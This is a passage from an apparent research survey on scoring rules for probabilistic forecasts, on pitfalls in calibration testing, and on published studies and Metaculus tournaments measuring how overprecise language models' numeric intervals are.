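A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In this section the number is a penalty, so lower is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

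The interval score needs only one interval. For a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0).$$

The score is the interval's width plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 per unit. Tom's interval was 60 million ounces wide and contained the outcome, so he scores 60. Ines's interval was 30 million ounces wide and missed by 2.4 million, so she scores 30 + 20 × 2.4 = 78. If the deficit had been 119 million ounces, she would have scored 50 and beaten him.

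The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. If Ines lowers her lower bound by one unit, her penalty for width rises by 1, and her penalty for a miss falls by 20 whenever the outcome is below the bound. This reduces her expected penalty as long as she thinks the chance of such an outcome is above 5%, so her best lower bound is her 5% quantile.

The log score uses the forecast's probability density f at the outcome:

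$$S = -\ln f(y).$$

With normal distributions, Tom scores 4.28 and Ines 4.95. The difference of 0.67 nats (units of natural logarithm) means Tom's forecast had about twice the density of Ines's at 117.6. For a yes-or-no question, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with a step at the outcome:

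$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. In words, it is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it is just the absolute error. Tom's CRPS is 10.4 million ounces and Ines's is 12.5. For forecasts recorded as quantiles, Bracher and colleagues describe the weighted interval score, which averages interval scores at many levels with weights of α/2 and comes close to the CRPS.

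These scores differ in how severely they penalize forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. The table gives the expected scores for normal, correctly centred forecasts when the true standard deviation is 1.

| Stated standard deviation | Width of 90% interval | Expected penalty for misses | 90% interval score | Log score above its minimum (nats) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0 | 15.96 | 16.0 | infinite | 0.80 |
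| 0.5 | 1.64 | 4.62 | 6.3 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 6.58 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The log score penalizes narrowness most. With a stated standard deviation of s, its expected excess over the minimum is

$$\ln s + \frac{1}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Halving s gains 0.69 nats from the first term, because the density at the centre doubles, but loses 1.5 from the second, because every outcome is now twice as many stated standard deviations from the centre. The net loss is 0.81 nats. Doubling s loses 0.69 from the first term and gains 0.375 from the second, for a net loss of 0.32 nats.

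The CRPS penalizes a forecast more for being too wide than for being too narrow. Doubling the standard deviation raises it by 16%, while halving it raises it by only 8%. A forecaster who gives a single number with complete certainty has the same expected CRPS, 0.80, as one whose distribution is 2.8 times too wide. A tester who wants to catch overprecision should therefore not rely on the CRPS alone. The interval score penalizes doubling and halving the standard deviation about equally.

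The scores can also rank forecasts differently for a particular outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, which could be the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast gets the better log score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the second gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so a planner might well prefer the weighted interval score's ranking.

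Neither a good score nor good coverage guarantees the other. Bracher and colleagues scored two statistical models that predicted a season of US flu one week ahead. Their intervals were about equally wide on average. The 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes for one model and 100% for the other, so the first model's coverage was closer to the nominal 80%. But its weighted interval score was worse, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25, because it received larger penalties for outcomes that fell outside its intervals.

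Small changes to a proper score can make it reward overprecision. The US flu forecasting contest once used a log score that counted the probability placed on the correct bin and its neighbours. Suppose three neighbouring bins are equally likely and the tolerance is one bin. A forecaster who puts 100% on the middle bin gets a perfect score whatever happens, while an honest forecaster who puts a third on each is penalised two times out of three. The contest also limited how bad a log score could get, to avoid infinite penalties. This limit makes the score improper too, because a forecaster loses nothing by cutting an already tiny probability to zero.

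When questions have different units, a miss of one million people on one question can swamp every question about interest rates in the average. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before computing the interval score, so that the score depends only on ratios. Taking logarithms works only for quantities that are always positive. With this method, Tom scores 0.45 and Ines 0.63. Renda and colleagues instead divide a model's average CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five data points. A ratio below one means that the model's distributions scored better on average than that estimate.

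### What can spoil the test

Leaked answers make overprecision harder to detect. If a model has seen the answers to a quarter of the questions, and its intervals contain all of those answers but only 70% of the rest, its overall coverage will be 77.5%. Its intervals on the leaked questions can also be very narrow, so the model looks both better calibrated and sharper than it is. A search tool can also leak information. If it returns an article from the day before the outcome, the test measures forecasts made one day ahead, regardless of the question's stated horizon.

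Correlated questions make the result look more certain than it is. Dorst gives an extreme case, an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. You draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so your record will be badly miscalibrated even though your reasoning was correct.

Milder correlation also makes the test less precise. Suppose 1,000 questions come in 50 groups of 20, such as 20 prices that depend on the same oil shock, and misses within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the measured coverage is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 1. The test is only as precise as one with about 208 independent questions. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups, rather than single questions, when estimating the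 standard error.

Selecting forecasts by their outcomes can make a perfect forecaster look overprecise. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals have a 90% chance of containing the outcome in every round. But among rounds with outcomes above 2, the intervals contain only 67% of outcomes, because outcomes that large are often unexpectedly high. If we grouped the rounds by the forecast's centre, which is known beforehand, the intervals would contain 90% of outcomes in every group.

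Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage falls as the true answer gets larger. Selection probably explains only part of the fall, because their answers range from below 1 to above 100,000 and a forecaster can usually tell in advance whether a question is about a percentage or a population. Sorting the questions by the model's median forecast instead would show how much it explains.

Selection can also produce the hard-easy effect when researchers sort questions by how many answers were right. Dorst simulated a forecaster that knew the exact bias of every coin. It was perfectly calibrated over all runs, but in runs where only 60% of its guesses came true, its average confidence was 72.7%. It knew that more of the coins than usual had a low bias in those runs, but it could not foresee bad luck, so its confidence did not fall all the way to 60%.

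Unit errors barely affect coverage but can greatly worsen an average score. Suppose Tom once gives his silver forecast in tonnes when the question asks for millions of ounces. His interval becomes 3,266 to 5,132, the outcome is still 117.6, and his interval score is nearly 65,000. Over 1,000 similar questions, this one error raises his average from about 75 to about 140. Renda and colleagues excluded one small model from their main comparison because it misinterpreted units. That is reasonable for studying how models judge uncertainty, but anyone who uses the model will get its unit errors too. A tester should check the largest misses for unit errors and report the score with and without them.

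Finally, a prize for the best rank can reward overprecision even when the score is proper. Suppose that 50 people forecast ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, and that only first place wins anything. If everyone honestly says 80%, each has a 2% chance of the prize. If one of them instead says 95% on every question, that person's expected log score worsens from 0.50 to 0.64 per question, but their chance of winning rises to 38%, because they beat everyone else if at most one event fails to happen. Overprecise forecasters will therefore be common among both the winners and the losers of a short contest. A tester should compare average scores, with their standard errors, rather than ranks.

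### What a bad record proves

Dorst asks when failing every one of these checks on a clean set of questions is evidence that a forecaster was irrational, meaning more confident than their evidence justified. The inference works under two conditions. The tester must know nothing relevant that the forecaster didn't know, and the questions must be independent once we fix how confident the forecaster ought to have been.

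In Dorst's example, Calvin was 80% confident in each of 50 answers. You don't know how confident he should have been on average, and you consider every figure from 60% to 99% equally likely. Dorst defines substantial overconfidence as a justified confidence below 75%, so you start with a 37.5% probability that Calvin was substantially overconfident. Then you learn that 70% of his answers were true. If both conditions hold, your probability should rise to 78%. But if you have learned that the test was tricky, so that even answers deserving 80% confidence would be right only 70% of the time, your probability should instead fall from 37.5% to 22%.

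Dorst extends the argument, more tentatively, to 90% intervals. Someone who gives such an interval is 95% sure that the truth is above the lower bound and 95% sure that it is below the upper bound. In Dorst's simulations of hard tests, no more than 75% of the statements that a rational person is 95% sure of are true. The truth can't lie beyond both bounds, so the two error rates of 25% add up to a miss rate of 50%, which is about what psychologists find.

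This defence works better for a short quiz on one subject than for a long list of unrelated questions, where bad luck and misleading evidence are more likely to cancel out. In Dorst's experiment, 200 Americans compared the populations of cities. Their answers departed substantially from the simulated rational answers, though by less than their calibration suggested. The data closely fitted a model in which people reason well from evidence that is sometimes misleading, but Dorst thought of applying that model only after seeing the results.

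If a model's intervals have missed too often, they were too narrow for the outcomes that occurred. They are more likely to be too narrow next time if the new questions resemble the old ones and if many separate events, rather than a single shock, caused the misses. If a model's 90% intervals have covered 75% of outcomes on many questions like yours, it makes sense to treat the next one as a 75% interval, whether poor reasoning or misleading evidence caused the misses.

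## What interval tests of language models show

When 11 language models gave 90% intervals for events after their training data ended, none came close to 90% coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko asked each model 1,000 questions and let it search news articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, covering 79.1% of outcomes, while Grok 4 covered 76.4% and GPT-5.4 covered 75.3%. GLM-4.7 (62.7%) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%), which anyone can download, did worst.

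If the errors are normal, Gemini's intervals should have been about 1.3 times as wide and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. The standard error of Gemini's coverage is only 1.3 points if the questions are independent, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall. It could explain the order of some models, though. GPT-5.4 was 0.7 points ahead of the older GPT-5.1, which had the better interval score.

The shortfall may be larger on questions whose answers are not yet known. Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions, and two ask for figures that were probably public before the test period began in September 2025: the yearly climate finance that developed nations have agreed to provide by 2035, a $300 billion goal that dates from November 2024, and the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash. A model that finds such a figure in an old article can give a narrow interval that contains the answer,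 which raises its coverage without any forecasting.

### Where forecasts of future figures go wrong

When the correct answer was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. Sorting questions by their correct answers probably exaggerates this difference.

Coverage also fell as the number of searches rose, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think that harder questions lead to more searches, which seems more likely than searching itself lowering coverage. Because the number of searches is known before the outcome, this comparison avoids the selection problem, and users can treat a high number as a warning sign. If errors were normal, intervals needed to be about 1.1 times as wide after one round and 1.8 times as wide after five to reach their stated coverage.

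All of the models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when the middle of the interval was further from the truth. But they widened them too little, as the students did when they knew less about the area of Singapore.

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, this time with a background note but no search. The models gave wider intervals at higher levels, but coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. The log interval scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 improved at higher levels, whereas a calibrated forecaster's expected score gets worse because each unit of a miss is penalized more (20 points at the 90% level and 40 at 95%). The models' intervals at the lower levels must therefore have missed some outcomes by wide margins.

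The models did worse when the prompt left out the confidence level. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%, while their log interval scores rose from about 7 to about 11. If GPT-5.1's unprompted "plausible range" for the population of Montreal is typical of such answers, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing the true figure.

Intervals at a lower nominal level were also too narrow in forecasts of scientific experiments. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how a planned change to a machine-learning program, such as stronger regularization (a penalty on complexity), would affect the program's performance on unseen data. Across 144 experiments and six versions of the prompt, the model's 80% intervals covered only 46% to 54% of the results. When the prompt included a card for an explanation of the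 planned change, the intervals were 21% wider on average, but coverage was no higher (49.3%, against 51.4% without the card).

In another set of experiments by Ning and colleagues, adding an explanation doubled the average width of the intervals for changes in accuracy, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61%. If every interval had doubled in width around the same centre and the errors were normal, coverage would have reached about 91%. Average width can double when a few intervals widen greatly and most barely change, so a larger average width doesn't show that a model has become less overprecise.

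Software built to forecast can do much better. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model that learns from many numerical time series and outputs quantiles directly. On 97 forecasting tasks, its coverage fell 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points short of the nominal level for the intervals tested. The comparison with language models is loose, because this model receives past values of the series it forecasts, while a question about a silver deficit may come with only a sentence of background.

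### When better models make worse forecasts

In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception. They asked up to 29 models for five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing. The tests included a strategy game, simulated epidemics and weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962.

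In measles forecasts two weeks ahead, models with higher scores on general benchmarks had better CRPS values (a rank correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy). At 20 weeks the correlation was −0.41. The more capable models raised their 90% quantiles to follow the growth in cases but left their 10% quantiles almost unchanged. In most seasons the epidemic then peaked well below the 90% quantile. The more capable models did better in a control test with steady linear growth and similar crashes, so crashes alone did not cause the negative correlation.

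The error in these forecasts was too much confidence that growth would continue. They were not simply too narrow, since raising only the upper quantile makes an interval wider. Widening both ends would push the upper quantile even further from most outcomes, so the right correction is to put more probability on growth ending.

Merrill and colleagues also turned the same game forecasts into probabilities of crossing a single threshold, and the more capable models did better on those. A benchmark of only yes-or-no questions could therefore rank the models in the opposite order from a test of their full distributions.

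### Estimates of existing facts

Several tests use questions about existing facts, which differs from forecasting because all the uncertainty is epistemic. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of overprecision from cognitive science to numerical questions of this kind. Their prompts set the confidence level, as the psychologists' instructions did, and a later stage refined the answers.

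Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions. Models give the lower and upper bounds as whole powers of ten, so a miss means that the true order of magnitude fell outside the interval. Across several small commercial models, 99% intervals covered the answer only 65% of the time on average.

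Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to its coverage, which was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the dip at 95% may well be chance. Someone who asked for a 99% interval because mistakes would be serious got little or no more protection than a 90% interval would have given.

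Hobor, Brcic and colleagues found the lowest coverage in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026). They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and requested 95% intervals. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across models. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

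The studies used different nominal levels, so the widening factor is a fairer way to compare them than coverage. The factors below assume normal errors centred on zero.

| Study | What models estimated | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 |
| Ning and colleagues | Results of 144 planned experiments | 80% | 46–54% | 1.8–2.1 |
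| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 99% | 65% on average | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 |

The factors for Hobor and colleagues are so large partly because the models' intervals were centred on the wrong values. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. A conformal correction could bring coverage close to 95%, but reducing the bias would allow much narrower intervals.

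Their wording may also have lowered coverage by leaving unclear what the interval should contain. They asked for "a 95% confidence interval", a phrase that published surveys use for sampling error alone. A survey of several thousand people can have a very narrow confidence interval, and a model that imitates one will give a narrow range even if it is guessing the percentage. Whatever the cause, a user who copies the wording will get the same narrow intervals.

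Renda and colleagues used two of the same data sources, the health survey and the Glassdoor jobs site, but got a less extreme result. They prompted models to choose a whole distribution and explained that its spread should reflect uncertainty about the average being estimated. If a normal distribution is calibrated, 80% of true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean. For company funding, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80%, so their distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been. Their distributions were also too narrow for health, but too wide for jobs. The prompt may not be the only reason the two studies differ, because the models were also different and mostly older.

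Whether distributions were too wide or too narrow didn't determine which subject scored worst. For jobs, where distributions tended to be too wide, o4-mini's CRPS was 2.42 times that of an estimate from five data points. The ratio was 1.17 for health and 1.01 for company funding. Funding varies enormously between companies, so five data points probably give a poor estimate that is easy to match. The models tended to overestimate in all three subjects, with more than a quarter of true values falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Their stated uncertainty was a useful guide to their errors for health, but not reliably for jobs or funding.

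### Confidence when the true probability is known

A single outcome can't show what probability a forecaster should have given. Michael and colleagues solved this problem with LifeEval, their test on age at death. Suppose a model is told that a man has lived to at least 25, guesses that he will die at 78, and is 35% confident of being within five years. Life tables give the probability that such a man dies at each age from 73 to 83. The sum of these is the true probability that the guess is within five years, and the difference between that sum and 35% is the error in the model's confidence.

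On the hardest questions, which allowed one year, models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, they were 80.5% confident when the true probability was 92.0%. The researchers set the difficulty before seeing any answers, so this hard-easy effect can't come from sorting questions by their results.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

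| | Average confidence | Average true probability | Correlation between the two | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (5) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Chat models (6) | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 | 0.73 |

In the last column, 0 means that confidence falls exactly as much as it should when a question gets harder, and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with how much room for error it had. Both groups guessed ages almost as well as possible (the best achievable average was 56.8%), so the chat models' main weakness was in judging how likely they were to be right.

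Some models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than 70% of the questions. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their values in the last column, 0.18 and 0.33, were still far below those of most chat models, so memorization doesn't explain the whole advantage.

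Reasoning models also misjudge their chances of being right on some tasks. When Michael and colleagues gave the models answers to check, 52% of which were correct, Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident and got 42% right. Strong chat models can also respond too little to difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that GPT-4o's confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

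LifeEval tests how well models estimate the probability that a given range contains the answer. People are much better calibrated at this than when they produce the range themselves, so a model's good result on LifeEval may not carry over to intervals it produces.

### Whether more reasoning or searching helps

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting, giving the models a background note but not letting them search. The table shows the coverage of the models' 90% intervals.

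| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of effort on coverage when they pooled their models. The intervals became wider relative to the estimates but did not contain the true value more often. Renda and colleagues also found no consequential effect.

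The type of question may explain the difference. More reasoning can help a model work through the possible outcomes of an event, but it can't help much with a survey result the model never learned. Opus 4.5's typical error in the study by Hobor and colleagues was about 23% at every effort level, although the same model gained seven points of coverage on news questions.

Low effort can also look better than it is. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, because it used up its token budget before answering. The questions it did answer tended to be easy. A comparison of effort levels should use only questions that the model answered at every level.

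Merrill and colleagues mostly kept reasoning to a minimum. Among models that did reason, the link between higher capability and worse long-range forecasts in the strategy game was stronger, at −0.56 instead of −0.42. This suggests that reasoning doesn't stop models from projecting growth too far. It doesn't show that reasoning made any particular model worse, because the two figures come from different sets of models.

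The studies also seem to disagree about whether search helps. Qin and Andriushchenko report that it improved results, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions from each data source, web search made estimates worse overall. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models compared, but the drop could be due to chance.

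Hobor and colleagues measured the error of the central estimate, whereas the other study measured coverage. Their questions were about statistics that are rarely published, so a search may return a similar figure for the wrong year or group, and a model that relies on it can end up with a less accurate estimate. News articles are more likely to contain the information needed to answer a news question. In both studies, strong models gained least.

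Even on news questions, search may not improve coverage for every strong model. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 68.0% with search and between 69.9% and 72.7% without it. These differences are small, and the effort settings may not match, but they are what we would expect if a model narrows its interval after reading articles that add little new information.

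### Why the intervals are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution but uses only a slice of it in any one answer. They call this the perception tunnel. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random from one answer to the next. The model reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the whole distribution. An interval with nominal level 1 − α contains that share of the slice, so if the whole distribution is calibrated,

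$$\text{coverage} = \beta(1 - \alpha).$$

Coverage can't rise above β, however high the requested level. The table compares this prediction for GPT-4o-mini with a simpler one, in which errors are normally distributed and the intervals are too narrow by the same factor at every level. Both predictions match the result at 99% by construction.

| Requested level | Measured coverage | Perception tunnel (β = 0.65) | Same factor at every level |
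|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The tunnel explanation fits much better. It also predicts that the gap between nominal level and coverage grows with the level, as Qin and Andriushchenko found for larger models. But the FermiEval results would fit just as well if a model ignored the requested level and gave roughly the same interval each time. Answering in whole powers of ten also leaves little room for fine adjustments to the interval.

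The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer are better evidence for the tunnel theory. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from these probabilities, coverage rose to 85% for 90% intervals and to 90% for 99% intervals. The probabilities therefore contained information about uncertainty that the model's written bounds left out. The theory also implies that repeated answers to one question should vary, and Epstein and colleagues use it to derive a way to pool them.

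They suggest that reasoning makes overprecision worse, because the final answer depends on one line of reasoning out of many possible ones. Good reasoning should reduce uncertainty, so some narrowing is justified. But if unjustified narrowing were the main cause of overprecision, more reasoning effort should give narrower intervals and lower coverage. Hobor and colleagues found wider intervals at higher effort, and Opus 4.5 had higher coverage on news questions, so this part of the theory looks weak.

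Another possible cause is neglect of the unknown, which is Moore's explanation for overprecision in people. Michael and colleagues point out that a model may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing. If this is the cause, intervals should be worst where the most can go wrong, and mentioning the alternatives should help. Merrill and colleagues tried a mild reminder, telling models that the current trend "may or may not continue", but this didn't remove the problem for COVID-19 cases or hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series did remove it. Naming the hyperinflation data had no effect, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks.

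In one forecast of Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but gave this correct alternative far too little weight. It followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. This resembles the commuting experiments, where people knew that they might have the wrong category in mind but didn't lower their estimates.

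Overconfidence may also come from the human ratings that developers use to adjust models. Michael and colleagues note that raters who prefer confident answers could teach a model to sound surer than it should. If so, a model should be more overconfident after this training than before it. Merrill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions made considerably worse long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics. But the larger version also did considerably worse than the smaller one, so training is not the only cause.

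*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related result from asking models for their confidence in each of four answer options. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. A model's tendency to defend its own answers could come from its training as an assistant, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

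A general push towards confidence can't explain why models were underconfident on the easiest LifeEval questions. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to noise, the same loose link between confidence and accuracy that can produce the hard-easy effect in people. Noise also affects intervals. In the earlier example, 90% intervals whose width varied at random had 79% coverage, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which was the best result in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. Random variation in width could account for that result, but it would have to be much larger to account for the lowest, 61.5%.

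None of these explanations fits every result. The most useful clue is that models sometimes have the information they need, in their answer probabilities or even in their written reasoning, but don't use it when they set the bounds. Asking a model to be less confident may therefore help less than using a method that extracts this information.

### Newer models, and people

These tests cover several generations of models. Epstein and colleagues tested small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the newest models in LifeEval included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Hobor and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Merrill and colleagues up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Qin and Andriushchenko up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ning and colleagues used the DeepSeek V4 family. None of the tests include the strongest models of late 2026. Coverage has tended to improve with each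 generation, but it improved only slightly from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, so there is little reason to assume that a newer model's intervals are wide enough.

The models' results in Qin and Andriushchenko's test are not directly comparable with those from experiments on people, whose 90% intervals usually cover less than half of the true values. The models may look less overprecise, but they could search the news, while the people answered different questions, generally from memory. A fair comparison would give both the same questions and the same information.

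Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a two-year study in which the university's researchers compared people with four chatbots. Both groups overestimated beforehand how well they would do, but only the people lowered their estimates after doing the task. The study tested overestimation, so it doesn't show whether people or chatbots give narrower intervals.

Moore (2026) registered a more direct comparison in April, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, but the registration gives no results. People and models each report a whole distribution, and Moore compares its mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the centre) with that of the true distribution. A reported deviation smaller than the true one counts as overprecision.

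This measure detects forecasters who underestimate how much the world varies, but it can miss those who get the variation right and put the distribution in the wrong place, which was the main problem in the commuting experiments. Detecting both errors would also require counting how often the outcomes fall inside each group's intervals.

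## What tournaments with AI entrants show

Forecasting tournaments come close to such a comparison, because people and language models answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run a series of tournaments since 2024 for bots, automated forecasters built on one or more language models. As a benchmark, it also pays human forecasters with strong records, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions. The tournaments provide good evidence about who forecasts better but much weaker evidence about whether anyone's intervals are too narrow.

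### How a Metaculus tournament works

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in the tournament held from January to April 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

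Some questions required a single probability, such as the probability that Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Multiple-choice questions required a probability for each option. Numeric questions required a whole predictive distribution, for example over the average US price of gasoline in April 2026.

Metaculus uses versions of the log score in which higher is better. One of them, the peer score, compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so they can't reveal an error that every bot shares. If all the bots gave intervals half as wide as they should be, their average peer score would still be zero.

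The comparison with the Pros uses a head-to-head score:

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{Pro team's probability for what happened}}\right).$$

If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score −29. On a numeric question, the score uses the densities the two teams gave to the outcome instead of probabilities.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. This keeps luck on the shared questions from deciding who is on the team. The team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their distributions on numeric ones. When the bots disagree, that average is wider than a typical member's distribution, so a team can be calibrated even if each bot is overprecise.

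### Results on numeric questions

The two tournaments of 2024 had only yes-or-no questions. Wilson and Bash describe the first tournament that also had numeric and multiple-choice questions, held in the first quarter of 2025. The bot team lost to the Pros on all three question types, and Metaculus found the same in the second quarter. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and the bots were slightly ahead on numeric questions.

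| Tournament | All questions | Yes-or-no | Multiple-choice | Numeric | Numeric questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 | 20 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 | 21 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −2.51 | −5.02 | +3.47 | 21 |

The Pros answered 27 numeric questions in spring 2026, but the score of +3.47 covers only the 21 with continuous outcomes. The other six presumably had outcomes that Metaculus scores as a list of separate values. Based on the score for all questions, the bots averaged about +1 on those six, so their lead across all 27 was about 3 points.

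Some of this may be luck. Metaculus gives no confidence intervals for the numeric scores, because there were few questions and the scores were not normally distributed. Its intervals for all questions together imply that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 18 points in spring 2026. If numeric scores varied about as much as the rest, an average over 21 questions had a standard error of about 9 points in the earlier tournament and 4 in the later one.

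By that rough measure, the bots' numeric deficit in the second quarter of 2025 was probably real, and so was the 27-point improvement afterwards. The lead of 3.47 points is smaller than its standard error, so it could be chance, as could the drop from −8.7 to −23.2 between the first two tournaments.

In the most recent results, from summer 2026, the bot team's overall score was −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the spring score (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

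### What a bad numeric score can mean

A score of −23.2 doesn't tell us that the bots' distributions were too narrow. Suppose that errors are normal, that the Pros are calibrated with a standard deviation of 1, and that the numeric score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of densities. Each of the following faults would then give the bots an average of −23.2. (With a smaller multiplier than 100, the faults would have to be larger.)

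| Fault in the bots' forecasts | Size of the fault | Coverage of the bots' 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Same centre as the Pros, but standard deviation too small | 34% too small | 72% |
| Same centre as the Pros, but standard deviation too large | 77% too large | 99.6% |
| Right width, but centre always too high | 0.68 standard deviations | 82% |
| Calibrated, but based on less information | Errors 26% larger | 90% |

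Only the first fault calls for wider intervals. We can't tell from the score alone which fault the bots had, and real bots probably have a mixture.

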